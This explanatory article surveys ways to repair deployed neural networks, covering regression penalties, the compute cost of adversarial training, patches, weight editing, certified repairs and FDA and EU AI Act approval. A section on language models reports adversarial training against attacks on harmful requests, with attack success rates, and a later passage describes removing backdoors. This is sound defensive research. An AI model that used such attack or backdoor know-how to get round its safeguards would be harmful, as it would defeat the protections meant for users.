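$$\lambda\,\big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbb{1}[\text{old answer right}]\big)\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x) - f^{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ and $f^{\text{old}}$ are the new and old networks' class scores, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the old network was right and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the penalty for a given change in the scores is six times as large on an image the old network got right as on one it got wrong.

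Angioni and colleagues took replacements of robust networks that improved both clean and robust accuracy, and tested this penalty on the ten that caused the most regressions under attack. They also tested the penalty combined with adversarial training, and their own method, RCAT. RCAT keeps the new network close to its starting point on every input, and close to the old network only on inputs where the old one resisted the attack. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with installing the new network as is.

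| Method | Errors on unaltered images | Negative flips | Errors under attack | New failures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip penalty | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| Flip penalty with adversarial training | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The original penalty worked on unaltered images but destroyed much of the networks' robustness, because the fine-tuning used only those images. RCAT avoided most of this damage, but it reduced new failures under attack by an average of fewer than four of the 2,000 test images. The RCAT results are better evidence that engineers can improve clean accuracy without losing robustness than that they can prevent new failures under attack.

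A company can also keep the old network and combine it with the new one. The simplest way is to average their probabilities. If the old network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the new one gives it 0.4, the average is 0.65 and the answer remains "cat". You and colleagues tested five ways of combining networks on five repairs. For Apricot's repair of the face classifier, all three side effects they measured (regressions, attack success and unfairness) became smaller, and accuracy stayed fairly high. However, averaging can bring back old errors when the old network was confidently wrong.

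*DeepPatch* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the network's original filters and adds replacements for some of them. A switch selects the filters for each image based on whether it looks more like a clean or a damaged picture. On CIFAR-10, the competing methods lost more than 15 points of clean accuracy when they raised robust accuracy above 45%, while DeepPatch retained the original clean accuracy. But these tests altered images through blurring and movements such as shifts and rotations, and an attacker who knew about the switch could try to fool it too. Combining networks also helps against stronger attacks. In *VanillaBench*, MixedNUTS is the robust CIFAR-10 classifier closest to the best ordinary one under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and it combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

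The safest repair may be a very small one. Nakagawa and colleagues at Fujitsu tested small repairs on a network that sorted pictures of cars into seven classes. Their program edited only the weights most closely tied to the failures, between 16 and 309 of them in the settings they describe. It scored each candidate repair on the share of failures it corrected and the share of correct answers it preserved, weighting the second up to eight times as heavily. In some runs, one newly broken answer reduced the score to zero.

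The team tried 66 settings, ten times each. For pictures of the front or back of a car, they found a repair with no regressions, but it improved accuracy only slightly. For partly hidden cars, they could keep overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid regressions, perhaps because objects can hide a car in so many ways. Putting more weight on preserving correct answers reduced both regressions and repairs, and some settings left the network almost unchanged.

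Checking more of the correct answers unexpectedly made the results worse, because each regression then lowered the score by less. With a weight of 6, a regression lowered the score by $6/500 = 0.012$ points when 500 images were checked, but by only 0.006 when 1,000 were. The score also counted every correction equally, so the search tended to correct failures that were easy to fix or had many similar cases, even if a rare one mattered more to the customer.

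## What does a repair cost?

The further training in a repair can take from a few minutes to several weeks on graphics processors (GPUs). Adversarial training usually needs the most computation because it computes new attacks at every step. People also have to find and label failures, test the new network and sometimes get it approved. For a small network, this work can cost far more than the training.

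### Why attacks multiply the computing

An ordinary training step has a forward pass, which runs images through the network, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Each step of a PGD attack also needs a forward and a backward pass, to find the gradient with respect to the pixels. A weight update with $k$ attack steps therefore takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary update, or about eleven times as much for the usual ten steps.

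*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this rule and compares training times on CIFAR-10. Training with a seven-step attack took 5,418 minutes, 6.9 times as long as the 780 minutes of ordinary training. The rule predicts 8 times as long.

The rule overestimates a little because an attack step takes less compute than an update. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, the backward pass of an update takes about two, one to carry the gradient back through the layers and one to calculate the gradients for the weights. An attack does not change the weights, so its backward pass can take only one unit. Ten attack steps and an update then take $10 \times 2 + 3 = 23$ units, or 7.7 times the 3 units of an ordinary update. TRADES also trains on the unaltered image, which adds 3 units and raises the ratio to 8.7. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly put the compute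 for training with a ten-step attack at nine times that of ordinary training.

### Cheaper attacks and sudden collapse

The "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues computes the gradients for both the weights and the pixels in one backward pass, then uses them to update the network and the attack at the same time. It trains on each batch of images eight times in a row to give the attack several steps, and makes an eighth as many passes through the dataset to compensate. This took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for the seven-step method, but clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with that method.

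Another approach uses an attack with a single large step, so each update needs two pairs of passes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that such attacks, which researchers had long considered too weak for training, can work if each one starts from a random point within the budget. Their network reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after six minutes on one graphics card. But much of the speed came from a better learning-rate schedule and less precise arithmetic. With the same changes, training with a seven-step attack reached 45% in 17 minutes, so the single-step attack was less than three times as fast.

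Single-step training can also fail abruptly. When Wong and colleagues left out the random start, or raised the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, the network got 0% of images right under a PGD attack, although its clean accuracy was still above 85%. They call this catastrophic overfitting. Robustness to new images disappears within a few epochs, whereas in robust overfitting it declines gradually. Stopping training before the collapse kept robust accuracy at about 40%, but clean accuracy was only 71%.

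In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the collapse to training with attacks that always have the same size. Under single-step attacks, a collapsed network trained at 8/255 did well at 6/255 but much worse at 2/255. It had learned to give the right answer near the points that the training attacks reached, but it was unreliable between those points and the original inputs. Multi-step attacks can find this weak region. A test that used only the training attack would miss the problem, because accuracy under that attack often rises during the collapse and can exceed clean accuracy.

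The collapse comes with some warning. Teymourian and colleagues compare the direction of the gradient before and after the attack step. In one run, the two directions began to diverge about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly fell. Training already computes both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation. Their method, SORA, also varies the step size, shortening it when the gradient changes quickly.

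Fast methods can take a long time to tune. On a set of medical tissue images, two earlier single-step methods with their published settings classified under 2% of attacked images correctly, while SORA classified 35.5% correctly. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the earlier methods, but found either none that worked or ones that did much worse on other datasets. Each setting an engineer tries requires another training run, so the whole repair can take much longer than one successful run.

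In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) ran more than twenty methods three times each, with the same network and training schedule. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Method | Training time | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6,954 s | 44.3% | 0.1 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 s | 50.5% | 0.2 |
| LIET, single-step | 2,605 s | 50.0% | 0.2 |
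| FGSM-RS-CS, single-step | 1,824 s | 48.6% | 0.4 |
| FGSM-RS, single-step with random start | 1,902 s | 43.1% | 5.3 |
| ELLE, single-step | 2,943 s | 32.5% | 25.3 |

The best single-step methods nearly matched PGD with weight averaging in less than half the time. This is the fairer comparison because the single-step methods also used weight averaging. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped to develop, did well on all three of their datasets. Other methods were less consistent. NuAT reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with weight averaging reached 26.9%. Some methods save time by using more memory. On a larger dataset, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB, four times as much as PGD.

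### Large vision models and language models

The computing required rises quickly with model size. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adversarially trained two versions of CLIP on ImageNet. The smaller took about 10 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The larger took about six days on four A100s, or 58 times as many GPU-hours. Generating captions for the training images took another ten days on two A100s, nearly as much computing as training the larger model. *Generalist++* (2025) reduced the attack from ten steps to three in its ImageNet experiments to save computing. By the $k+1$ rule, an update then takes four times as much computing as an ordinary one, instead of eleven.

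Attacks on language models are harder to find because an attack cannot move a word slightly in the direction of the gradient. A program has to try many replacement words and run the model on each. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) avoids this search by attacking the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it. An attack can change these numbers gradually, as it can with pixels. Other methods change the signals in the hidden layers.

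*MixAT* (2025) compares the costs for Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. The last column shows the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several kinds of attack succeeded.

| Method | What the training attacks change | GPU-hours | Estimated cost | Requests with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | text | 128 (A100) | $192 | 77.5% |
| CAT | embeddings | 13 (A100) | $20 | 67.5% |
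| MixAT | paraphrased text, then embeddings | 8 (A100) | $11 | 15% |
| MixAT with text search | the same, plus some searched text | 16 (H200, a faster GPU) | $80 | 7.5% |

Xhonneux and Günnemann describe embedding attacks as orders of magnitude more efficient than text attacks, but the whole training run was only about ten times more efficient, partly because updating the model still takes time. A model can also become robust to altered embeddings that match no real text while staying vulnerable to text that people can type. MixAT therefore alters the embeddings of paraphrased attacks, which takes little extra computation. But after this training, Zephyr complied with only 74% of harmless test requests, down from 98.8%.

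The costs in *MixAT* are low partly because the training adjusts only small sets of added weights. Costs grow roughly in proportion to model size, and MixAT cost $53 for a model with 32 billion weights.

Training fewer weights does not reduce computing in proportion, because signals and gradients still have to pass through most of the model. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with language models that classify text. They started from a hidden-layer method in which an eight-step attack used about two-thirds of the computing. They trained only an addition to the model equal to 0.0118% of its weights, and computed the attacks on a smaller copy without a quarter of the units in certain layers. Together, these changes reduced the computing per training step by only 29.6%, and robustness fell moderately.

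### How long whole-network repairs took

You et al. timed each of their 16 methods on a computer with two RTX 3090 graphics cards. The table gives the times for the methods that change the whole network. A dash means they did not report a time because the method lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10S | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSGMix | 13 minutes | 2.7 hours | 25.5 hours |
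| HybridRepair | 1.4 hours | 3.9 hours | – |
| DeepRepair | 4.4 hours | 10.7 hours | 35.4 hours |
| HUDD | 6.8 hours | 3.0 hours | 12.1 hours |
| Apricot | 227 hours | 147 hours | – |
| Editable Training | – | 323 hours | – |

Apricot is slow because it trains 20 extra networks. If training them took nearly all of Apricot's 227 hours on CIFAR-10, each network took about 11 hours. Editable Training retrains the network while making trial corrections, so each update includes extra gradient steps.

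DeepRepair runs a style-transfer program on many of its images, while FSGMix only blends simple operations. DeepRepair took 20 times as long as FSGMix on CIFAR-10 but only 1.4 times as long on ImageNet, perhaps because both methods spent most of their time there training the much larger network. Repair time also depends on the number of passes through the data. ImageNet has about 27 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but DeepRepair took only eight times as long on it, so it probably made far fewer passes.

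The times exclude collecting the repair set and probably also the search for good settings. An engineer who tries DeepRepair on ImageNet with five learning rates needs about a week on the same computer. Mistakes can also waste computing time. Tseng and colleagues used 1,247 GPU-days to train their Go networks with a new architecture, and they estimate that less precise arithmetic would have reduced this to 563.

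### Data, updates and interrupted service

Finding failures can take longer than labelling them, because people also have to check many correct answers. If a network is wrong on 7% of ordinary images, they have to check about 14,300 random images to find 1,000 failures. If it is wrong on 57% of noisy images, they have to check only about 1,750 of those. Customer complaints are a cheaper source, but they miss errors that customers do not notice.

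Methods also differ in the data they need. You et al. recommend Apricot and Editable Training to developers who have the original training data but little else. HUDD, HybridRepair, FSGMix and DeepRepair need additional data. All six use at least part of the original training data, so a company has to store and protect that data for as long as it may need to repair the network.

*PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues) argues more broadly against retraining a whole network after release, because the company then has to send the full network to every device, maintain separate versions for different environments, and interrupt the service during each update. It proposes attaching a small patch instead. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the retraining methods used all 50,000 original images together with 100 failures, while the patch needed between 1,682 and 2,847 images in total. An update to the patch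 and its detector contained 8 to 23% as many weights as the full network.

The amount of data that must be sent to update a deployed network depends on the network's size and where it runs. The largest network in these experiments has 2.5 million weights, or about 10 MB at four bytes each, so sending it is easy. A language model with seven billion weights is 14 GB at two bytes each, and sending it to 100,000 devices would mean transferring 1.4 million GB. If the model runs in a few data centres instead, only those need the new version.

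The argument for separate versions is plausible when one camera faces snow and another tropical rain, but Fang and colleagues' results only partly support it. DeepRepair corrected an average of 31.2% of AllConvNet's failures when each repair targeted one of fifteen kinds of damage, and 30.4% when a single repair covered all fifteen. AugMix did better with the single repair, correcting 31.1% of failures compared with 26.1% for the separate repairs. The comparison is rough because the mixed failures may have included more of the noise that AugMix handles well. Still, a company should check whether one version is enough before it agrees to maintain fifteen, each with its own tests.

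Interruptions are easiest to avoid in a data centre, where a company can run the old and new networks side by side and move users across gradually, although it needs extra hardware during the move. A device with room for only one network may have to stop during the update.

### Costs that return with every prediction

Fine-tuning and adversarial training usually leave the network the same size, so predictions take no more computation than before. Some repairs take little work to make but add computation to every prediction. A PatchNAS detector checks every input, even though the patch acts only on suspicious ones. Averaging the answers of an old and a new network roughly doubles the computation per prediction. A warning in the prompt, like the one that protected Gemini 2.0, needs no training but gives the model more text to process each time.

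An addition to the network uses GPU time on every prediction, so it can eventually use more than DeepRepair, which took 35.4 hours on two cards, or about 71 GPU-hours. If the addition takes 0.1 milliseconds per prediction, it will reach that total after about 2.5 billion predictions. A service that makes ten million predictions a day would get there in about eight months, while a hospital with a thousand scans a day would need about 7,000 years.

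### Testing and approving the network again

A test result describes the network with the weights it had at the time. The network uses the same weights for every input, so after even a small repair, the old result is only indirect evidence about the repaired network.

The number of test inputs needed depends on how rare an error the company needs to rule out. If the repaired model makes no new errors on $n$ randomly chosen inputs, the company can be 95% confident that the negative flip rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 labelled inputs, and a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

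Engineers can reduce the labelling by running the original and repaired networks on a large set of unlabelled inputs and having people label only those on which the answers differ. If 2% of 100,000 answers change, people label 2,000 inputs and find every new error in the set. This method misses inputs on which both networks give the same wrong answer. It also doesn't save much labelling for language models, because they can word an equally good answer in many ways. Tests with strong attacks need a lot of computing too, which is why *MixAT* used only 40 harmful requests in its main evaluation.

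A repair to a regulated product may also need new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can also authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for medical AI, a plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain its X-ray software on images from new scanners and release the update only if it still detects enough tumours.

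A manufacturer that follows the authorised plan does not need a new application for each update. This works for failures the manufacturer can foresee, such as poorer accuracy on new equipment. An unexpected failure may require a change outside the plan, and a new medical use generally needs a separate application.

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in many medical devices. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then assess the system again, either on its own or, in some cases, with an outside body. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

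Retraining is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. But the requirements cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a repair that makes a network easier to attack could count as one, even if it corrects the reported failures. A substantial modification can also bring an older system under the high-risk rules. Under the original Act, most of these rules would start to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

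Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if the added training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Repairs like those in *MixAT* use far less.

### One repair from report to release

Suppose a company runs an image classifier the size of DenseNet121, with about 8 million weights, on 5,000 outdoor cameras. Customers report errors in fog, and the company decides to use DeepRepair. The training time comes from the ImageNet experiment of You and colleagues, and the price of $1.50 per GPU-hour for an A100 comes from *MixAT*. All other figures are assumptions, including hourly wages of $100 for engineers and $30 for image labelers.

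| Step | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the report and find the cause | 24 engineer-hours (assumed) | $2,400 |
| Find 2,000 failures, half for repair and half for testing | check 5,000 foggy images, 40% of them failures, at 10 seconds each (assumed) | $420 |
| Train and tune | 71 GPU-hours per run (measured), five runs (assumed) | $530 |
| Test for new errors | label 2,000 changed answers at 10 seconds each, plus 40 engineer-hours (assumed) | $4,170 |
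| Document the change and get approval | 80 engineer-hours (assumed) | $8,000 |
| Release and monitor | send 32 MB to each camera at $0.10 per GB, plus 24 engineer-hours (assumed) | $2,420 |

The total is almost $18,000, and computing accounts for about 3% of it. The exact share depends on the assumptions, but if the company used adversarial training and needed eleven times as much computing, training would cost about $5,800, which is still less than the rest of the repair.

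Expert labels would change the result much more. If the pictures were medical scans and a doctor needed five minutes for each at $150 an hour, labelling the 7,000 images would cost $87,500 instead of about $580. The costs in the table are also for a repair that passes its test on the first attempt. If the repair causes too many new errors, the company has to train and test again, at about $4,700 each time.

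## When does another kind of repair do better?

A small repair can do better than retraining when the failure is narrow and engineers have few examples or little time. Some small repairs also come with a proof that the network now handles particular inputs correctly. But small repairs correct fewer ordinary, scattered errors than retraining does. When a failure is dangerous, keeping the system away from the conditions that cause it is faster than changing the network.

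### Correcting signals inside the network

PatchNAS, the method of Fang and colleagues, leaves the released network unchanged and adds a small patch network that corrects its internal signals. The original network consists of several stages, each a group of layers. Engineers attach a small classifier, called a probe, to every stage and use it to estimate where a failure arises. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a stage $S$ with $|S|$ weights, they compute

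$$f(S,x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\theta\in S}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\,|\,x;\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the label. A high value means that small changes to the stage's weights would strongly affect the answer. The program treats the stage with the highest value as the faulty one, although the most sensitive stage need not be the one that caused the error.

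Nobody knows the correct label of a new image, so the engineers train a gate to estimate these values from the signals alone. If the estimates add up to more than a threshold, the patch processes the signals that enter the faulty stage, and the program adds the result to the stage's own output. For all other images, the network runs without the patch.

Fang and colleagues repaired networks separately for each of fifteen kinds of noise. The table shows the average share of unseen failures that each method corrected. Each CIFAR-10 repair used 100 failures, and each Tiny-ImageNet repair used 2,000.

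| Network | PatchNAS | DeepRepair | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet (CIFAR-10) | 37.4% | 31.2% | 26.1% (AugMix) |
| WideResNet (CIFAR-10) | 35.1% | 31.9% | 28.7% (FSGMix) |
| DenseNet (CIFAR-10) | 34.4% | 32.2% | 31.7% (FSGMix) |
| MobileNet-V2 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 23.3% | – | 21.2% (AugMix) |

The patch did best on damage that causes many failures. It corrected 58.5% of AllConvNet's failures under Gaussian noise, compared with 47.6% for AugMix, but only 15.4% under changed brightness, where all four other methods did better. When one repair had to cover all fifteen kinds of noise on WideResNet, the patch corrected 30.3% of failures, compared with 34.6% for AugMix. The patch may be most useful when few failures are available. With 1,000 failures instead of 100, DeepRepair corrected 55% of AllConvNet's failures in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, and nobody has published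 a comparison with PatchNAS using that many.

Most PatchNAS repairs took under ten minutes, while many of the other methods needed hours. The PatchNAS time excludes training the probes and part of the search for the patch's structure, which engineers can do before any failure occurs.

If the gate misses a failure, the network's wrong answer stands. If it reacts to an image that the network gets right, the patch may spoil the answer. Suppose a network gets 9,300 of 10,000 ordinary images right, and the gate reacts to 90% of the failures and 10% of the rest. The patch then receives 630 failures and 930 images that the network got right. If it corrects 35% of those failures, it fixes about 220 answers. It therefore does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 24% of the 930 correct answers.

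The gate in the experiments was roughly this good. In most cases, a randomly chosen failure had at least a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, and in the worst case 80%. To limit the harm, Fang and colleagues also trained the patch on original images that set off the gate. PatchNAS had the highest accuracy of the five methods on a mixture of clean and noisy images, so the gate's mistakes did not cancel the patch's gains there. But they do not report how often the patch turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and the mixture contained more failures than ordinary use would, which favors the gate.

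*DeepProv* repairs a network by adjusting its existing signals rather than adding a patch. A program records which units respond to clean and to attacked images, and how strongly. A second network learns to tell the two sets of recordings apart, which helps identify the units most involved in the attack. While the repaired network runs, the program switches off units that respond only under attack and moves other suspicious signals towards their usual values on clean images.

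Repairing a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks raised its accuracy under PGD from 3.1% to 63.3% and lowered its clean accuracy from 87.9% to 84.7%. Under an attack called SIT, the repaired model's accuracy was only 9.1%. Repairing a digit classifier against APGD-DLR, a stronger form of PGD, raised its accuracy under a simple one-step attack only from 5.9% to 9.2%. An engineer would therefore need to know which attacks to expect. The ResNet18 repair also relied on a detector to select suspicious images, so an attacker could try to evade the detector too.

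Preparing a DeepProv repair took between 2 and 1,400 minutes, with an average of 400, mostly because generating attacks is slow. The average is close to the 486 minutes that Jeddi and colleagues needed for adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, though the hardware differed. With DeepProv, engineers do not have to change any weights, but the repair is not reliably faster than adversarial fine-tuning.

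### Editing a few weights

According to the Arachne paper, the program uses gradients to find a small set of weights that affect the failures more than the correct answers. It then searches for better values for those weights by differential evolution. Each candidate is a list of new values for the chosen weights. To make another candidate, the program adds a scaled difference between two candidates to a third, and keeps the result if it scores better. For example, if three candidates give one weight the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the scale is 0.5, a new value could be $0.2 + 0.5(0.9-0.5) = 0.4$.

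Arachne, which changes only a few weights, rarely breaks answers that were already correct. Its average negative flip rate was 0.48%, the same as DeepRepair's. But it corrected only about 5.4% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 0.34% on ImageNet, where the search took almost eight hours. In a large network, many weights contribute to each answer, so changing a few may not be enough.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, choose which weights to repair using Shapley values, which divide a joint result fairly among its contributors. Suppose unit A alone raises the score of a wrong label by 2, unit B alone by 1, and both together by 5. A adds 2 if it is counted first and 4 if it is counted after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. B adds 1 if it is counted first and 3 if it is counted after A, so its value is 2. A real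 network has too many possible orders to average over, so the program uses Deep SHAP, an approximation that needs only one backward pass.

The program compares these values in the faulty network and a clean reference network, picks the layers where they differ most, and then picks units within those layers. A search algorithm called CMA-ES tries random changes to the selected weights and learns from the most successful ones which weights should change together. It scores each change by how much it reduces the failure, how much it lowers accuracy, how far the signals depart from normal, and how large the change is.

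The choice of units matters. On one network, the repair cut the success of an attack by 95% when it changed the 20 or so highest-ranked units, but by only 0.5% when it changed random ones. The method also removed most backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants during training to force a particular answer. Backdoor repairs took 80 seconds on average, compared with almost four hours for CARE, an earlier search-based method.

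Two features of the experiments limit how far the results apply to a released network. In the backdoor example, the clean reference was the same network before the attack, and a company that still had that version could put it back into service. For ordinary errors, a company usually has no version that gets them right to use as a reference. In the adversarial attack experiments, the repair and test images came from a single set, made with a one-step attack on the original network. New attacks on the repaired network might succeed far more often, as with KataGo and Gemini.

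In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited the weights of networks for medical decisions and repaired all 16 flaws it had detected. In the main test, 14 of the repairs broke no correct decisions, and the other two broke 2 and 18 correct decisions. Ordinary fine-tuning also repaired every network, using 0.6 seconds of computing per run. For networks this small, editing weights is more attractive for understanding a flaw than for saving computing.

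Repeated edits can also degrade a network. *REPAIR* (2025) tests successive corrections of facts in DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small language model. Its method scored 0.93 out of 1 on giving the corrected answers after one edit, but 0.59 after 1,000. Over the same range, its score on leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell from 1.00 to 0.61. A company that expects hundreds of corrections should plan to retrain eventually.

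### Repairs with a proof

When fine-tuning fails to correct an error, we can't tell whether a better learning rate would have worked. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this uncertainty by turning a repair into a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Fast solvers can find an exact solution to such a problem or prove that none exists.

Their toy network computes $y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ for inputs between 0 and 2. It gives −0.5 for $x = 0.5$ and −1 for $x = 1.5$. Suppose the first answer should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the weights of the two units, and $c$ the change to the second unit's constant. If the same units stay active, the new answers are

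$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5a, \qquad N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c$$

Both are linear in $a$, $b$ and $c$. The smallest total change that meets the requirements is $a = 0.6$, $b \approx 1.13$ and $c = 0$, which gives −0.8 and −0.2.

In an ordinary network, these changes would also make the second unit become active at $x \approx 0.47$ instead of 1, and the output for 0.5 would be −0.73, outside the permitted range. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore use two copies of the network. An unchanged copy determines which units are active, and the repair changes only the copy that calculates the values.

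The split makes the toy network's output jump from −1.6 to about −0.47 at $x = 1$, because the second unit no longer starts from zero when it becomes active. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of that point would get very different answers. Running two copies also adds computation to every prediction.

For a classifier, the correct label's score must exceed all the others, which is also a set of linear inequalities. The method guarantees correct answers for every input in the repair set with the smallest possible change to the chosen layer. If the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer in the split network can correct the whole set. In networks built from ReLUs and similar functions, the guarantee can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every image on the line between a clean digit and its foggy version. But the necessary calculations are practical only for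 lines or, in medium-sized networks, flat surfaces, and the guarantee does not cover foggy digits outside the repair set.

A proof about the repair set also does not guarantee accuracy on other inputs. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, APRNN, a later method that uses linear programming, cut the success of an attack on a ResNet18 by 96.7%, but the network lost 34% of its clean accuracy. Another network lost only 0.6%. Sun and colleagues were testing APRNN as a competitor to their own method, so better settings might have reduced the loss.

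*ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to attacks. Each successfully attacked image $x_i$ has a region around it, made up of every version in which no pixel value differs by more than $r$. The verification program DeepPoly calculates an upper limit on how far each wrong label's score can exceed the correct label's within this region. Engineers train a small patch to push these limits below zero. Once all the limits are negative, no change of up to $r$ per pixel can fool the repaired network on that image. If training stalls, the repair program divides the region and tries again, but it may run out of attempts and return a network without a guarantee.

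The proof covers only the regions around the given images. A new photograph would almost never match an old one to within a few steps in every pixel, so nearly all new inputs fall outside these regions. For those inputs, the program picks a patch by a rule of thumb. In experiments, Chi and colleagues found that robustness also improved on other images, but the proof doesn't cover this. Adversarial training offers no proof even for the images it used, though it is meant to protect all inputs.

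*WARP* (2026) applies a similar approach to transformers that classify text. It changes one layer near the output, requiring that the change correct the failures and preserve chosen correct answers. As the repair set grows, however, it can become impossible to meet all these requirements at once.

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For the small networks in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), rounding changes the output by only about $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit numbers. But companies often run networks with 16-bit numbers to save memory. In the medical experiment, every edit that wrote weights of 100,000 or more failed at 16 bits, probably because the usual 16-bit format cannot hold numbers above 65,504. Engineers should therefore test a repair at the precision the product will use.

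### When the surroundings change

A neural network that steers a machine may be safe until someone puts a new obstacle in its way. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start from a controller with a barrier certificate. This is a function $B$ that is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe one. It must also satisfy

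$$B(\text{next state}) \le \lambda\,B(\text{current state}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

in all states that are not unsafe. A machine that starts with $B \le 0$ can then never reach a state with $B > 0$, so it stays safe.

A new obstacle invalidates this proof only near the obstacle. The program draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside the box, it first uses a linear program to look for a new last layer for the certificate, without changing the controller. If this fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and if that fails too, it retrains both for the box. It then checks that the machine can cross the edge of the box safely.

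On four small control problems, the local repair method handled all five new obstacles added to each. Retraining everything succeeded only for the first obstacle on three of the problems and otherwise failed to finish in two hours. Where both worked, local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average, with a range of about 3.5 to 26 times. The first repair for a pendulum took over 15 minutes, and later ones took about a minute and a half. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

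A shield is a program that checks each action as the machine runs and replaces unsafe ones. Over 200 runs of one problem with three obstacles, the shield took 573 seconds in total, while the local repairs, which are made only once, took 96 seconds. A shield makes more sense for a temporary obstacle.

This guarantee covers every state the machine can reach, so it is much stronger than a guarantee for a list of images. It also requires much more knowledge, because engineers need an accurate model of how the machine moves and sensors that can locate the obstacle. The program checks conditions on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. The method is therefore far from ready to certify a robotaxi in city traffic.

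### Smaller repairs on ordinary errors

In the comparison by You and colleagues, the neuron-level methods corrected 7.32% of ordinary errors on average, with a relative accuracy loss of 1.01%. The layer-level methods corrected 5.99%, with a relative accuracy loss of 0.50%.

I-REPAIR, a neuron-level method that trains selected weights, shows that a good repair rate can be misleading. On CIFAR-10 it corrected 19.59% of the network's errors, or about 2.7% of all test images, but it introduced new errors on 7.36% of test images, so the network became less accurate overall.

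The main attraction of these methods is speed on small networks, as the table of repair times shows.

| Method | Level | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | layer | 13 seconds | 4 minutes | incompatible |
| 3M-DNN | layer | 17 seconds | 49 seconds | out of memory |
| INNER | neuron | 35 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Arachne | neuron | 1.2 minutes | 19 minutes | 7.7 hours |
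| CARE | neuron | 4.5 minutes | 20 minutes | 65 hours |
| I-REPAIR | neuron | 17 minutes | 36 minutes | 144.5 hours |

On ImageNet, CARE and I-REPAIR took longer than DeepRepair, which trains the whole network. Neither layer-level method worked on all five datasets. REASSURE, the method from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), adds patches for the regions around failing inputs, but the version that You and colleagues tested needs three consecutive fully connected layers, and many modern image classifiers have only one. Five of the eight neuron-level methods ran on every dataset. VERE, which uses verification to choose its edits, could be applied only to the CIFAR-10 network, and NeuRecover needs earlier versions of the network for comparison.

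The comparison by You and colleagues is somewhat unfair to methods with guarantees, because it measured how many new inputs improved, while those methods are designed to correct listed inputs. The researchers also let 3M-DNN change only one part of each network to keep the computing manageable. They still recommend methods with guarantees where a task requires formal verification.

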